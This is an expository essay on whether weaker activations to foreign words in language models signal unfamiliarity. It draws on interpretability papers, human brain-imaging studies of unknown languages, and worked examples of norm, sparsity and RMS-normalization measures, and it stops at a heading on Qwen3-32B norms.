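# Whether Weaker Responses to Foreign Words Show Unfamiliarity in Language Models

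## The inference from a weak response to an unfamiliar word, and four explanations

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a huge body of text to predict what comes next. Suppose a researcher gives a model trained mostly on English the word *water*, and then *vellam*, the Malayalam word for water, written in Malayalam script. Malayalam is the main language of Kerala in southern India. The researcher records numbers the model produces as it reads each word, and their average is a fifth lower for the Malayalam word. It's natural to conclude that the model doesn't know the word.

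The average response to foreign words may be weaker because the words are unfamiliar to the model. It could also be weaker because the script is unusual, because the spelling looks like nothing in English, or because the model receives the words in fragments. Telling these explanations apart requires a rough picture of how the network processes a word.

### From word to activation

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens. Words that were common in the text used to build the tokenizer stay whole, and other words are split into fragments, so *water* is usually a single token and *vellam* in Malayalam script may be several. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, called its embedding, and passes it through a stack of layers. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google that researchers in this area often use, has 26 layers.

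Each layer has two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, so the vector for the last fragment of a word can come to reflect the whole word and the text before it. The feed-forward block then runs the result through thousands of small units, often called neurons. Each block adds its output to the token's vector, and the running total is called the residual stream.

An activation is the number that a unit outputs for a given input. Response strength is any summary of how large the activations are, such as the mean over some set of units or the norm of the residual stream. The norm is the vector's length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), and it can give a different result from the mean.

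### Native, foreign, familiar

A language is native to a model if it makes up a large part of the model's training data, and foreign if it is rare or absent there. For example, *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) lists Aya-23-35B as trained on 23 languages and Gemma 2 27B as trained on English alone, so Dutch is a training language for Aya but foreign to Gemma.

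Developers seldom publish each language's exact share of the training data, so researchers often estimate it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, sorted 31 languages this way and put Malayalam in the lowest band, with under 0.1% of pages. These estimates are rough. For instance, Yoo et al. suspect that Qwen3, which a Chinese lab built, was trained on more Chinese than the web share implies.

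Familiarity is how well a particular model has learned a particular word from training. A mostly English model's training data probably contains *bonjour* far more often than *borborygmus*, the English medical term for stomach rumbling. So a foreign word can be more familiar to a model than a word in its main language.

"Knows" needs a definition, and for names there are working ones. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) adopts a definition under which a name is known if the model gets at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it gets them all wrong. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, instead sorted Polish names by fame, into famous, real but obscure, and invented. The two definitions can disagree badly, because a model can recognise a name and still get the facts about it wrong. Under strict marking, the smallest of Brzezinka's four models did not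 answer reliably about any of 42 famous athletes, yet a probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's activations) distinguished the famous names from the invented ones almost perfectly.

### Who draws the inference

*Uncovering Cross-Linguistic Disparities in LLMs using Sparse Autoencoders* (Sin, Huseynov and Zhang, 2025) comes closest to drawing this inference explicitly. It reports lower activations in Gemma 2 2B for phrases in rarer languages, and interprets the gap in the early layers as a sign of "weaker encoding". It concludes from the especially large gaps for Malayalam and Marathi that these languages are "underrepresented in feature space". Applying this claim about languages to a particular word requires a further inference, since a model may have learned many words from a language it has hardly learned overall.

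A related idea appeared earlier in *Understanding the role of FFNs in driving multilingual behaviour in LLMs* (2024), a study of the multilingual XGLM models. In one part of the feed-forward blocks, the "combinators", units fired less often for Czech and Hindi, which had less training text. The paper suggests, as a possible interpretation, that such languages learn to use only a subset of the units. But in the later layers of another part, the "detectors", firing was sparser for English, French and German, so looking only there would have suggested the opposite rule.

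Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026) make the broadest claim, in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*. They argue that a model's activity spreads across many entries of the vector for patterns it has mastered, but stays concentrated in a few for patterns it has rarely seen. The claim is about sparsity rather than strength. Their main measure is the largest entries' share of the vector's squared length, which would not change if every activation doubled.

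Unfamiliar input may also activate different neurons instead of producing less activity. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025) raise this possibility in *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages*, warning that a model that understands its input poorly may activate neurons for "unfamiliar or noisy input". They therefore built part of their test material from word pairs that the models could already translate.

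### Four explanations

The inference is valid only if the strength of the response depends on how familiar the word is to the model. If it does, the mostly English model should respond strongly to *bonjour* and weakly to *borborygmus*, and equally familiar words should get equally strong responses whatever their language.

The response might instead track how typical the input is in any respect, including script, register and surrounding text. This explanation is called in-distribution processing here, where "in-distribution" means statistically similar to the training data. The word *water* is very familiar, for example, but it is atypical in the middle of a page of Malayalam. Typos are a cleaner example. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses a model trained from scratch on short stories written by GPT-4, which should contain almost no typos, and then puts one typo into each of a chosen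 share of the words. The model reads character by character, so a typo can't change how the tokenizer splits the word. The input is therefore atypical by a known amount, even though the model has seen the original words.

Script is the kind of atypicality that matters most for Malayalam, but its effect may not show up in an average. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) compares text in its native script with the same text in Latin letters. Switching scripts greatly changed which neurons responded, but the mean activation across languages and neurons stayed largely stable. This is some evidence that script isn't the whole reason for a lower mean, though it could still explain a lower value on a measure that covers a narrower set of units.

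A third possible explanation is similarity of form. Units that training has tuned to native spellings (or native sounds, in a speech model) may respond to anything that resembles them, familiar or not. If so, *blick*, which is not an English word but could be one, should get a strong response. *Vellam* might too when written in Latin letters, because it looks like *vellum*. In Malayalam script, it lacks that resemblance. Some foreign words are spelled exactly like native ones, such as *water*, which is also the Dutch word for water. Schut and colleagues had to set such words apart when they looked for English words inside models that were writing Dutch, because there is no way to tell whether *water* is the English word or the Dutch one.

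The last explanation is the training-data distribution, which is how much text in each language the model was trained on and in what mix. This distribution affects the tokenizer first. *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?* (2026) measures the share of a tokenizer's vocabulary used for text in a given language, and finds it notably low for Khmer, Tamil and Hebrew in nearly all the models it covers. When a language has few tokens of its own, the tokenizer splits its words into small pieces. The distribution also affects embeddings, because training seldom adjusts the vectors of rare tokens.

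A weak response may also reflect which units the researcher measured. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) counts neurons that fire often for one language and rarely for others. English had the fewest in every model, probably because its features are spread widely, while Quechua, Swahili and Tamil had very many in some models. These counts are hard to reconcile with the idea that a rare language simply gets less of the network. They also suggest that a researcher who picks units by their response to English may miss the ones that process Tamil.

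### How the explanations fit together

These four explanations are compatible. Training data is a distant cause, and the other three describe what the response tracks when the model reads the word. If the training data contained little Malayalam, each Malayalam word appeared only a few times (low familiarity), the script was rare (atypical input), and the model's units became tuned to the spellings of other languages (low similarity of form). All three can be true of *vellam* at once, and each would then weaken the response.

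*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) provides before-and-after evidence for the route through familiarity. Brzezinka trained probes to score how familiar Polish names were to a model, then correlated the scores with each name's page views on Polish Wikipedia. After further training on Polish text, the correlation rose from 0.102 to 0.277 for a model based on Mistral-NeMo and from 0.193 to 0.359 for one based on Llama 3.1. The tokenizer and architecture stayed the same, so neither can explain the change. The correlations are modest, and a probe's score is not a response strength, but the results show that more training data in a language can make a model's internal signal follow the fame of individual names more closely.

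Training data can also lower an average through tokenization. Yoo and colleagues point out that tokenizers split text in a rare language into more and shorter tokens, and that averaging over many fragments with little meaning in each could shrink a measurement regardless of how familiar the word is.

The causes occur together in ordinary text, so separating them requires unusual cases. For example, *blick* is unfamiliar but formed like an English word, *bonjour* is familiar despite its foreign form, and *water* on a page of Malayalam is familiar and English in form but appears in an untypical setting.

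### From "causes" to "shows"

Suppose that unfamiliar words really do cause weak responses. It doesn't follow that a weak response shows an unfamiliar word, any more than a cough shows tuberculosis. How much a weak response tells anyone depends on how often familiar words produce one too, and on how common unfamiliar words were to begin with. Bayes' rule puts the pieces together:

P(unfamiliar | weak) = P(weak | unfamiliar) × P(unfamiliar) / P(weak)

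Suppose, using made-up numbers, that half of all words are unfamiliar, and that 80% of unfamiliar words and 40% of familiar words produce a weak response. Out of 100 words, 40 unfamiliar words and 20 familiar words would produce weak responses, so a weak response raises the probability that a word is unfamiliar from 50% to 67%. It is evidence of unfamiliarity, but concluding that the word is unfamiliar would be wrong a third of the time. If only one word in ten were unfamiliar, a weak response would raise the probability from 10% to just 18%.

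Neuroscientists make a similar inference when they reason from activity in a brain region back to a mental process, which they call reverse inference. Poldrack examined Broca's area, which should have been a favourable case because the region has a long historical link to language. Activity there raised the probability that a person was using language from a starting value of 0.5 to 0.69, which *Understanding brain networks and brain organization* (2014) treats as relatively weak evidence. Activity in a region is strong evidence for a process only if few other processes produce it.

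In language models, unfamiliarity doesn't necessarily lower activations. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* examines two internal features of Gemma 2 2B, one that fires on familiar names and another that fires on unfamiliar ones. A researcher who measured the second feature would see a stronger response to unfamiliar names. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that the choice of measurement is part of the evidence for any claim about what happens inside a network.

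Weaker responses also don't reliably indicate rarer languages. Yoo and colleagues found that the norm of the residual stream in Qwen3-32B tended to rise with a language's share of the web (a rank correlation of 0.679, where 1 would mean the same order throughout). But Greek, which is in the middle band, had the lowest norm, below rarer languages such as Malayalam and Swahili. These norms were measured while the model was generating text, not reading it, so they are only indirect evidence on this question.

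There is a subtler trap. *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* notes that the starting probability in a reverse inference should always be the one for the task at hand. In the case of *vellam*, the researcher already knows that the word is Malayalam, so the rates that matter are the rates among foreign words. Overall rates can mislead completely, as another invented example shows:

| | Foreign words | Native words | All words |
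|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 450 of 500 weak | 30 of 100 weak | 480 of 600 weak (80%) |
| Familiar | 90 of 100 weak | 150 of 500 weak | 240 of 600 weak (40%) |

The totals are still 80% and 40%, but in this example the response depends only on the language. Whether or not the model knows them, 90% of foreign words and 30% of native words get a weak response. Of the 600 foreign words, 500 (83%) are unfamiliar. Of the 540 foreign words with a weak response, 450 (also 83%) are unfamiliar. Someone who knew that *vellam* was Malayalam would therefore learn nothing more from its weak response about whether the model knows the word. They would learn something only if the model responded differently to familiar and unfamiliar Malayalam words.

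## What brain recordings show when people hear languages they do not know

When people hear a language they don't know, the brain areas that handle language respond less than they do to a language the person speaks. This finding is much of the reason it's appealing to treat weaker responses in a language model as a sign of unfamiliarity, since it's reasonable to expect something similar in an artificial network that learned language from examples. But the result in people depends on which brain areas researchers record from and what they measure, and people who speak many languages often respond less to their native language than to one they learned later.

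### Native, unknown and garbled speech

The broadest comparison covers 45 languages from 11 families, usually with one male and one female native speaker of each. The 86 participants listened to short passages from *Alice in Wonderland* during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow nerve cell activity by a few seconds. Response strength here means the percentage change in that signal from a resting baseline.

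Each person heard clips in their native language, native-language clips masked by noise until the words were unintelligible, and clips in a language they didn't know. The unknown language was Tamil for 75 people and Basque for the 11 who had some exposure to Tamil.

The researchers measured responses in the language network, a set of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes. On the left side of the brain, the network's signal rose by 2.13% for native speech, 0.84% for garbled speech and 0.76% for the unknown language. The response to the unknown language was about a third of the native response, but far larger than the 0.04% rise for hard addition problems. Saima Malik-Moraleda, who led the study, says in Harvard GSAS's *Thinking Tongues* that these areas respond strongly to the native language and "much less so to the acoustically degraded or the foreign language".

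The garbled clips contained words that the listeners had known since childhood, yet the response was almost as weak as for Tamil, which makes it hard to read a weak response as a sign of unfamiliarity. *The Extended Language Network*, which uses the same kind of clip, offers the explanation that the language areas recognise words, build sentence structure and combine meanings, and can't do any of this with speech that the listener can't understand. If that is right, a weak response shows that comprehension failed, which can happen because the listener doesn't know the language or because of noise.

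### Polyglots and the native-language exception

Comparing a native language with an unknown one covers only the extremes of familiarity. To study the levels in between, Malik-Moraleda, Jouravlev and colleagues scanned 34 people who spoke five or more languages (*Functional characterization of the language network of polyglots and hyperpolyglots*, 2024). Sixteen spoke at least ten, and one had some command of 54. None had been bilingual from infancy.

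Medical Xpress' *For people who speak many languages, there's something special about their native tongue* (2024) describes the conditions. Each participant heard eight languages:

- their native language
- three languages they had learned, one to a high level, one to a moderate level and one to a low level, by their own rating
- two unknown languages from the same family as a language they could speak
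- two unknown languages unrelated to any they spoke

Half the participants heard passages from *Alice in Wonderland*, and the other half heard Bible stories.

All eight conditions engaged every area of the language network more than a control condition did, so even a completely unknown language produced some response. Among the languages that people had learned later, the response rose with proficiency. Inferring unfamiliarity from a weaker response depends on this pattern.

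Among unknown languages, the response was stronger for those related to a language the person spoke reasonably well. A Spanish speaker who has never studied Italian may still understand *notte* (night) because it resembles its Spanish cognate *noche*, a word with the same origin. The stronger response could therefore reflect partial understanding, or just speech that sounds familiar but isn't understood. Of the four explanations, the first would be familiarity and the second similarity of form. Malik-Moraleda leans towards understanding, but she calls the result a hint, and the team did not measure how much each person understood.

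The native language was an exception to the pattern, producing a response similar to or weaker than the response to a language learned later that the person spoke about equally well. According to Inquirer's *Study of polyglots offers insight on brain's language processing* (2024), many participants responded less to their native language than to other languages they knew, by about 25% on average. In some of them, the native language activated only part of the language network.

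The researchers think people have had so much practice with their native language that the network can process it with less work. The drop was largest for the Bible stories, which Evelina Fedorenko, the senior author, considers linguistically simpler than Lewis Carroll's prose. This fits the explanation, since simple text in the easiest language should take the least work. But different people heard the two sets of stories, so a difference between the groups could also have contributed.

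It's also unclear how far the exception extends beyond polyglots. Fedorenko qualifies the claim with "at least in this population", and the study replicated an earlier finding that polyglots respond less to their native language than bilinguals who are not polyglots. People usually learn their native language first and also use it most. To separate these two factors, the researchers hope to study people who moved to the United States very young and now speak English better than their native language. Training usually mixes a language model's languages together, so the model may have no counterpart to a first language.

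Even in people, though, a fairly weak response can mean great familiarity, because in these polyglots the response doesn't always rise with knowledge of the language. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the response is 1 for an unknown language, 2 for one the person barely speaks, 3 for one they speak moderately well and 4 for one they speak very well. If the response to their native language is 25% below the highest value, it is also 3. A researcher who saw only the 3 couldn't tell whether the person spoke the language moderately well or natively.

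None of this proves that language models respond less strongly to very familiar words, but it is a reason to test words at several levels of familiarity. An experiment that compared only very common words with unknown ones could find a difference and still miss a peak in response strength at intermediate familiarity.

Some other brain areas can respond more strongly to less familiar languages, so the result depends on where researchers record. The multiple demand network, a separate set of areas that becomes active during many kinds of difficult tasks, also became active when the polyglots heard languages other than their native one, Medical Xpress reports. *Neural stages of spoken, written, and signed word processing* describes a similar result from two studies of Spanish–English bilinguals. Their weaker language produced more activity than their stronger one in areas towards the back of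 the brain and in the right hemisphere. The difference began about 100 to 200 milliseconds into the processing of a word.

### Similar activity, different content

fMRI is too slow to follow individual words in running speech. Electrodes on the surface of the brain are fast enough, but researchers can use them only in people who need them for medical reasons. Bhaya-Grossman, Leonard and colleagues (2025), in *Shared and language-specific phonological processing in the human temporal lobe*, collected such recordings over about ten years from patients whose doctors were monitoring them for epilepsy.

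The study had 34 participants. The main comparison used 20 people who spoke Spanish, English or Mandarin and heard sentences in their own language and in one they couldn't understand. Another eight were fluent in both Spanish and English, and the rest spoke Russian, Arabic or Korean and knew English to varying degrees. Most of the electrodes that responded to speech lay over the superior temporal gyrus, a ridge along the upper part of the temporal lobe that is important for perceiving speech.

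Response strength, measured as high-frequency electrical activity (70 to 150 cycles per second), was similar overall for known and unknown languages. Of the 883 electrodes that were more active during speech than during silence, about 80% responded significantly to both. The native language did not produce consistently higher peak activity or significantly more active electrodes.

The researchers then asked what the activity encoded. For each electrode, they fitted a model that predicted its activity from moment to moment using features of the speech. To find out how much one feature mattered, they calculated how much of the variation in activity that feature alone could explain. Vowels, consonants and sharp rises in loudness explained about as much in a foreign language as in a native one. Four other features explained more in the native language:

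- where words begin and end
- how long each word is
- how common each word is
- how surprising each speech sound is, given what came before

Electrodes that significantly encoded these word and sequence features made up 34% of the speech-responsive electrodes for native speech and 12% for foreign speech.

For this part of the analysis, Spanish speakers and English speakers heard both languages, so each language was native for one group and foreign for the other. The sound of Spanish or English therefore can't by itself explain the difference. The bilinguals provide a further check, since they showed no significant difference between their two languages in how strongly their brains encoded these features.

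The clearest evidence came from word boundaries. Speech has no reliable pauses between words, so a listener must use knowledge of the language to tell the end of a word from the end of a syllable inside one. Bhaya-Grossman and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the two apart from the brain recordings. They measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen word boundary above a randomly chosen syllable boundary, so guessing scores 0.5. The AUC was 0.77 for native speech and 0.66 for foreign speech. The gap was wider where the sound gave less information about word boundaries, which suggests that the recordings reflected learned knowledge. In a wider group that included the speakers of Russian, Arabic and Korean, the AUC for English rose with proficiency in English.

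One electrode in the study shows how the content can differ so much while the total stays the same. In native speech, its activity dipped just after a word boundary and peaked at a syllable boundary, while in foreign speech it did not distinguish the two. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that both kinds of boundary are equally common. An electrode that gives 4 at word boundaries and 6 at syllable boundaries has the same average as one that gives 5 at both, but only the first one's activity contains any information about where the words are.

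Two languages could likewise produce the same mean activation in a language model even though the model recognises the words of only one. A researcher who relied on the mean would miss the difference, but a probe trained to find word boundaries might detect it.

The paper found that an area of the brain encoded words more weakly when participants heard a language they didn't know, but the area's overall activity was about the same. Nature Asia's *Speech perception is not lost in translation* (2025) describes the result that way. A press release from UCSF, where most of the team works, says instead that specialised neurons "failed to light up", which sounds like a drop in activity.

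The electrode results are compatible with the large drop in the 45-language study. The superior temporal gyrus processes speech sounds, which foreign speech also contains, while the language network's response depends much more on comprehension. The two studies also measured different signals.

### Models that predict brain responses

A researcher without a scanner can now simulate this kind of experiment with an encoding model. The model runs a stimulus, such as a recorded story, through an existing neural network and learns to predict people's brain responses from the network's activations. After fitting, it can predict the response to a stimulus that nobody has heard in a scanner.

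Several such studies cover more than one language. De Varda, Malik-Moraleda and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Computational Models Reveal Shared Brain Responses to 21 Languages*, used multilingual language models to predict fMRI responses in speakers of 21 languages. A reviewer explains in *Open reviews* (2025) that an encoding model fitted to responses in one language could predict responses in another without further fitting. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) tested the same kind of transfer between native listeners of English, Chinese and French, and *Multilingual Brain Decoding Reveals Shared Cortical Semantic Geometry* (2026) added English-Chinese bilinguals.

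These results concern languages that the listeners knew, and they measure how accurately brain responses can be predicted. *Multilingual Brain Decoding Reveals Shared Cortical Semantic Geometry*, for example, reports the correlation between predicted and observed responses, which would be the same if every predicted response were half as large. A high correlation across languages is therefore evidence that brains and language models organise meaning in similar ways, but it does not show whether an unknown language gets a weaker response.

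TRIBE v2, a model from Meta, predicts the responses themselves across the whole brain, which makes it a more tempting tool for this question. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) describes its design. It uses three existing networks, with Llama-3.2-3B processing text, Wav2Vec-Bert-2.0 processing sound and a third network processing video. Their weights are frozen, so they are not updated on the brain data. A transformer combines their activations over time, and a final layer converts the result into predicted fMRI signals at 20,484 points on the surface of the brain.

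The team trained TRIBE v2 on about 450 hours of fMRI from 25 people and tested it on 695 others. The model reproduced several known results about language. For example, it predicted that language areas respond more strongly to speech than to other sounds, and that areas that process meaning respond more strongly to sentences than to lists of words.

None of the language experiments that d'Ascoli and colleagues describe compares a known language with an unknown one. One of their test sets contains multilingual brain recordings of people listening to *The Little Prince*, but they used it to test how well their model, TRIBE v2, predicts responses to a story. Nobody appears to have published a test of TRIBE v2 with words that were foreign to the people whose brain recordings it was trained on.

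Suppose someone ran that test with Malayalam speech and TRIBE v2 predicted a weak response in the language network. One possible cause is that Llama or Wav2Vec-Bert represents Malayalam poorly and so gives the rest of the system little useful information. The weak prediction would more likely depend on the pattern of activations than on their overall strength, because TRIBE v2 rescales the vectors from each input network to a standard size before combining them.

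There is a precedent for the input limiting what TRIBE v2 can predict. To save memory, the system averages its video features over all positions in the image. *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model* (2026) points out that this removes the information needed to tell an object on the left from one on the right. Its hypothesis, stated before the model was run, was that the predicted response in early visual cortex would not show the usual difference between the two sides. Such a result would reflect the averaging step and would not be evidence that human vision ignores position.

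The other possible source is the people. The speech in the training data came from *Friends*, a few films and stories from the podcast The Moth, all in English. Only 12 of the 25 people heard any of it, because the other 13 watched videos without speech. A weak prediction for Malayalam might match how those 12 would respond to a language they don't know. But if the training data contained no responses to unknown languages, the model would be extrapolating, and it might predict the same response to Malayalam as to sounds that aren't speech.

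Two changes would help to separate these sources. A researcher could replace the input networks with ones trained on a large amount of Malayalam and refit the system to the same 25 people. If the predicted response rose, the original input networks were probably part of the cause. Researchers have already made a related comparison by matching speech networks trained on different languages to brain data. The researcher could instead keep the original input networks and fit the system to Malayalam speakers listening to Malayalam. A rise would then point to the listeners' language experience, though it could also come from fitting the system to Malayalam recordings for the first time.

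## Choosing a measure of response strength

An fMRI scanner gives a researcher one signal for each spot in the brain, but a language model produces thousands of numbers for each token at every layer. The researcher has to choose how to turn these numbers into a single response strength, and two sensible choices can rank the same pair of words in opposite orders.

### Four measures and three small vectors

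Let h be a vector with d entries, such as the residual stream for one token, where d is usually in the thousands. Its norm is

‖h‖ = √(h₁² + h₂² + … + h_d²)

The norm squares each entry, so one entry of 4 adds as much as four entries of 2. Some papers instead report the root mean square (RMS), which is the norm divided by √d, where d is the number of entries.

The mean absolute activation is

(|h₁| + |h₂| + … + |h_d|) / d

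The absolute values matter because entries of the residual stream can be negative. Without absolute values, (2, −2, 2, −2) would average to zero, the same as a vector of zeros.

Activation frequency ignores size and counts how often a unit is active. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) gives a common definition, with zero as the cut-off:

frequency of a unit in a language = tokens on which its value is above 0 / all tokens in that language

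Xu and colleagues use the same cut-off. Averaging the frequencies over all units gives the share of units active on an average token.

The last measure, Top-k energy, is about sparsity. It is the main measure of Jin and colleagues, who use "energy" for the squared size of an entry:

Top-k energy = sum of the largest k% of squared entries / sum of all squared entries

Three vectors with four entries each show how the measures differ. The last row anticipates RMS normalization, which comes up below.

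| | (2, 2, 2, 2) | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Mean absolute activation | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Share of entries above 0 | 100% | 25% | 100% |
| Largest entry's share of the energy | 25% | 100% | 25% |
| After RMS normalization | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (2, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |

Every measure gives the same value to two vectors that clearly differ. By norm, (2, 2, 2, 2) and (4, 0, 0, 0) are equally strong. By mean absolute activation, (4, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) are, although one has everything in a single entry and the other is perfectly even. Halving (2, 2, 2, 2) changes neither the share of active entries nor the share of energy, so those two measures can't detect a response that is weaker across the board. (For activation frequency this depends on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 1.5, halving the vector would take the share from 100% to zero.)

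The measures can also rank responses differently. The vector (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5) has a norm of 3 and a mean of 1.5, while (4, 0, 0, 0) has a norm of 4 and a mean of 1, so the first response is weaker by norm but stronger by mean.

Mean absolute activation is the hardest of the four to interpret, because it mixes length with sparsity:

mean absolute activation = RMS × (|h₁| + … + |h_d|) / (√d × ‖h‖)

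The fraction on the right is 1 when all entries are the same size and falls to 1/√d when only one entry is nonzero. A lower mean can therefore come from a shorter vector, a more concentrated one, or both. Jin and colleagues treat a lower mean as extra evidence of sparsity, but only when they compare inputs at the same layer and token position of the same model, where norms are broadly similar. Norms in Qwen3-32B differ by as much as half between languages, so comparing languages may well break that condition.

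Jin and colleagues use three other measures of sparsity that ignore scale. Hoyer sparsity compares the sum of the absolute entries with the norm, and it is 0 for (2, 2, 2, 2) and 1 for (4, 0, 0, 0). The Gini index, which economists use for income inequality, is 0 and 0.75 for the same vectors. Effective rank uses each entry's share of the energy to estimate what fraction of the entries the vector uses, here 1 and 0.25. Their finding that harder inputs give sparser final states is thus about shape, and the states could have any norm. The gap that Sin and colleagues report for Gemma 2 2B, 26% at its largest, concerns a different quantity, the activations of a sparse autoencoder (a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a sum of features).

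### When a norm difference can affect computation

Many current models rescale the vector to a standard size before passing it to the next block. That block therefore receives no information about the norm, so a lower norm does not mean it receives a weaker signal.

Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed the method that Llama, Mistral and Qwen3 use. It divides each entry by the vector's RMS and multiplies it by a gain, a constant that the model learns for that entry:

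output_i = g_i × h_i / RMS(h)

Doubling every entry of h also doubles RMS(h), so the output stays the same. With all gains set to 1, (2, 2, 2, 2) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both become (1, 1, 1, 1). Real code usually adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero, but this constant makes no practical difference at ordinary norms. LayerNorm, the older method used in GPT-2, also subtracts the mean, but it cancels a change of scale in the same way.

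The cancellation also depends on where the model normalizes. In a pre-norm model, each block normalizes its input. *The novelty exposed* (2026), a study of 40 technical reports on open models, finds that Qwen3's code keeps Llama's pre-norm design and adds another normalization inside the attention block, so the cancellation still holds. OLMo 2 instead normalizes each block's output, so its feed-forward blocks receive the raw vector, and halving that vector can change how their units respond.

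Even in a pre-norm model, the norm starts to matter once the block has finished, because the block adds its output to the original vector and not to the normalized one:

new h = h + F(normalized h)

*Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) points out that the same update barely turns a long vector but can turn a short one a lot. Suppose a block receives (1, 1, 1, 1) after normalization and outputs (1, 1, −1, −1). If the residual stream was (2, 2, 2, 2), it becomes (3, 3, 1, 1), a turn of about 27 degrees. If it was (1, 1, 1, 1), it becomes (2, 2, 0, 0), a turn of 45 degrees. Normalization can't undo this difference in direction, so the next block receives roughly (1.3, 1.3, 0.4, 0.4) in the first case and (1.4, 1.4, 0, 0) in the second.

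So a low norm doesn't reduce the role of a token's vector in the computation. If anything, it gives later blocks more influence over that vector.

How much more the vector turns depends on the size of the updates. An update at right angles to the stream and 5% as long turns the vector by about 3 degrees, and halving the stream's length raises this to only about 6. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that the relative size of the updates in Llama 3.1 70B fell sharply near the middle of the network and stayed low until the last few layers. In a model like that, a norm difference probably has its largest effect in the first half.

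Figliolia and Millidge also built a network in which the norm has no such effect. It outperformed ordinary transformers, and its advantage was larger in deeper networks. This is some evidence that the effect is large enough to matter in ordinary models, but the redesign also changed other things, including the directions in which blocks can write.

The norm can also affect the model's confidence in its output. Before predicting the next token, the model normalizes the vector one last time and converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. This normalization also cancels any uniform rescaling of the vector. But extra length in a direction that has no direct effect on the scores raises the RMS. Dividing by a larger RMS shrinks the components that determine the scores, which makes the model less confident.

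For example, suppose there are only two candidate tokens, and their scores are the first two of the normalized vector's four entries. The vector (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes (2, 0, 0, 0), so the scores are 2 and 0, and the model gives the leading token a probability of 88%. Changing the third entry of the original vector to 6.9 doubles the norm to 8, which shrinks the scores to about 1 and 0. The same token still leads, but its probability drops to 73%.

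*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) found neurons that work this way in GPT-2 Small and Llama 2 7B. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) directly tested this in versions of GPT-2 with the normalization removed. Disabling the three strongest of these neurons changed the prediction error of ordinary GPT-2 models but made almost no difference to the versions without normalization. A larger norm near the end of the network can therefore go with more uncertainty. An unfamiliar word might raise the norm there by making the next token harder to predict, though neither study looked at foreign words.

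In a pre-norm model, a difference in length alone cannot affect the output of the next block, but it can affect every block after that. If the difference arises just before the final normalization, it cannot affect the prediction. In a model like OLMo 2, a difference in length alone can also affect the next block.

The vectors for real words differ in direction as well as length, so a norm gap between *water* and *vellam* doesn't show that length affects the model's output. A researcher could test this by rescaling the vector for *vellam* at one layer to the norm of the vector for *water*, keeping its direction, and then running the remaining layers. If the output stays the same, the norm gap at that layer didn't affect it.

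### Layers, tokens and directions that dominate a norm

Norms also depend heavily on where the researcher takes them. In Llama-3.2-1B, *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) found that the mean norm grew from 9.26 at the start of the network to 941.86 at the end. When a block adds an update f, the squared norm becomes

‖h + f‖² = ‖h‖² + 2(h · f) + ‖f‖²

where h · f is positive if the update points broadly the same way as h. The norm therefore grows unless the update points far enough against the existing vector. An average over layers would mostly reflect the last few, so any comparison between languages should stay within one layer.

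The comparison should also stay within one model. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, continued training a small model with and without weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. The median size of the model's activations kept rising without weight decay and fell with it. If Malayalam text produces lower norms in one model than in another, the cause could be a training setting unrelated to Malayalam.

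Massive activations, which are hundreds or thousands of times larger than a typical activation, are a more immediate problem. They appear mostly at a single token, usually the first in the text, and change little with the input. McClendon and colleagues explain that attention weights must add up to one, so when no token is worth attending to, the weight goes to a token with little content.

A large norm on the first token could by itself produce a weak response to foreign words. Suppose a researcher gives the model one word at a time, with no start marker before it, and the first token has a norm of 1,000 while later tokens have norms of 100 (these numbers are invented). If *water* is one token, its mean norm is 1,000. If *vellam* in Malayalam script is five tokens, its mean norm is (1,000 + 4 × 100) / 5 = 280. The researcher can easily avoid this problem by placing every word after the same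 opening text and leaving the first token out of the average.

A few directions can dominate the norm even at ordinary tokens. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, examined 21 models on the same sentences in ten languages. In Qwen3-8B, at the layer where languages shared the most, two directions accounted for 98% of the variance, and random pairs of vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means identical direction. In XGLM-4.5B, it took 1,702 directions to account for 98% of the variance.

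In a model like Qwen3-8B, the norm may therefore mostly reflect how far a vector extends along a few dominant directions that nearly all inputs share. Holmström and colleagues found that information about the text's language lay mostly outside these directions. Two languages could therefore have nearly the same norm even if their vectors differ a lot outside the dominant directions. It would be worth computing the norm both on the full vector and with the dominant directions removed.

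### Norms across 31 languages in Qwen3-32B

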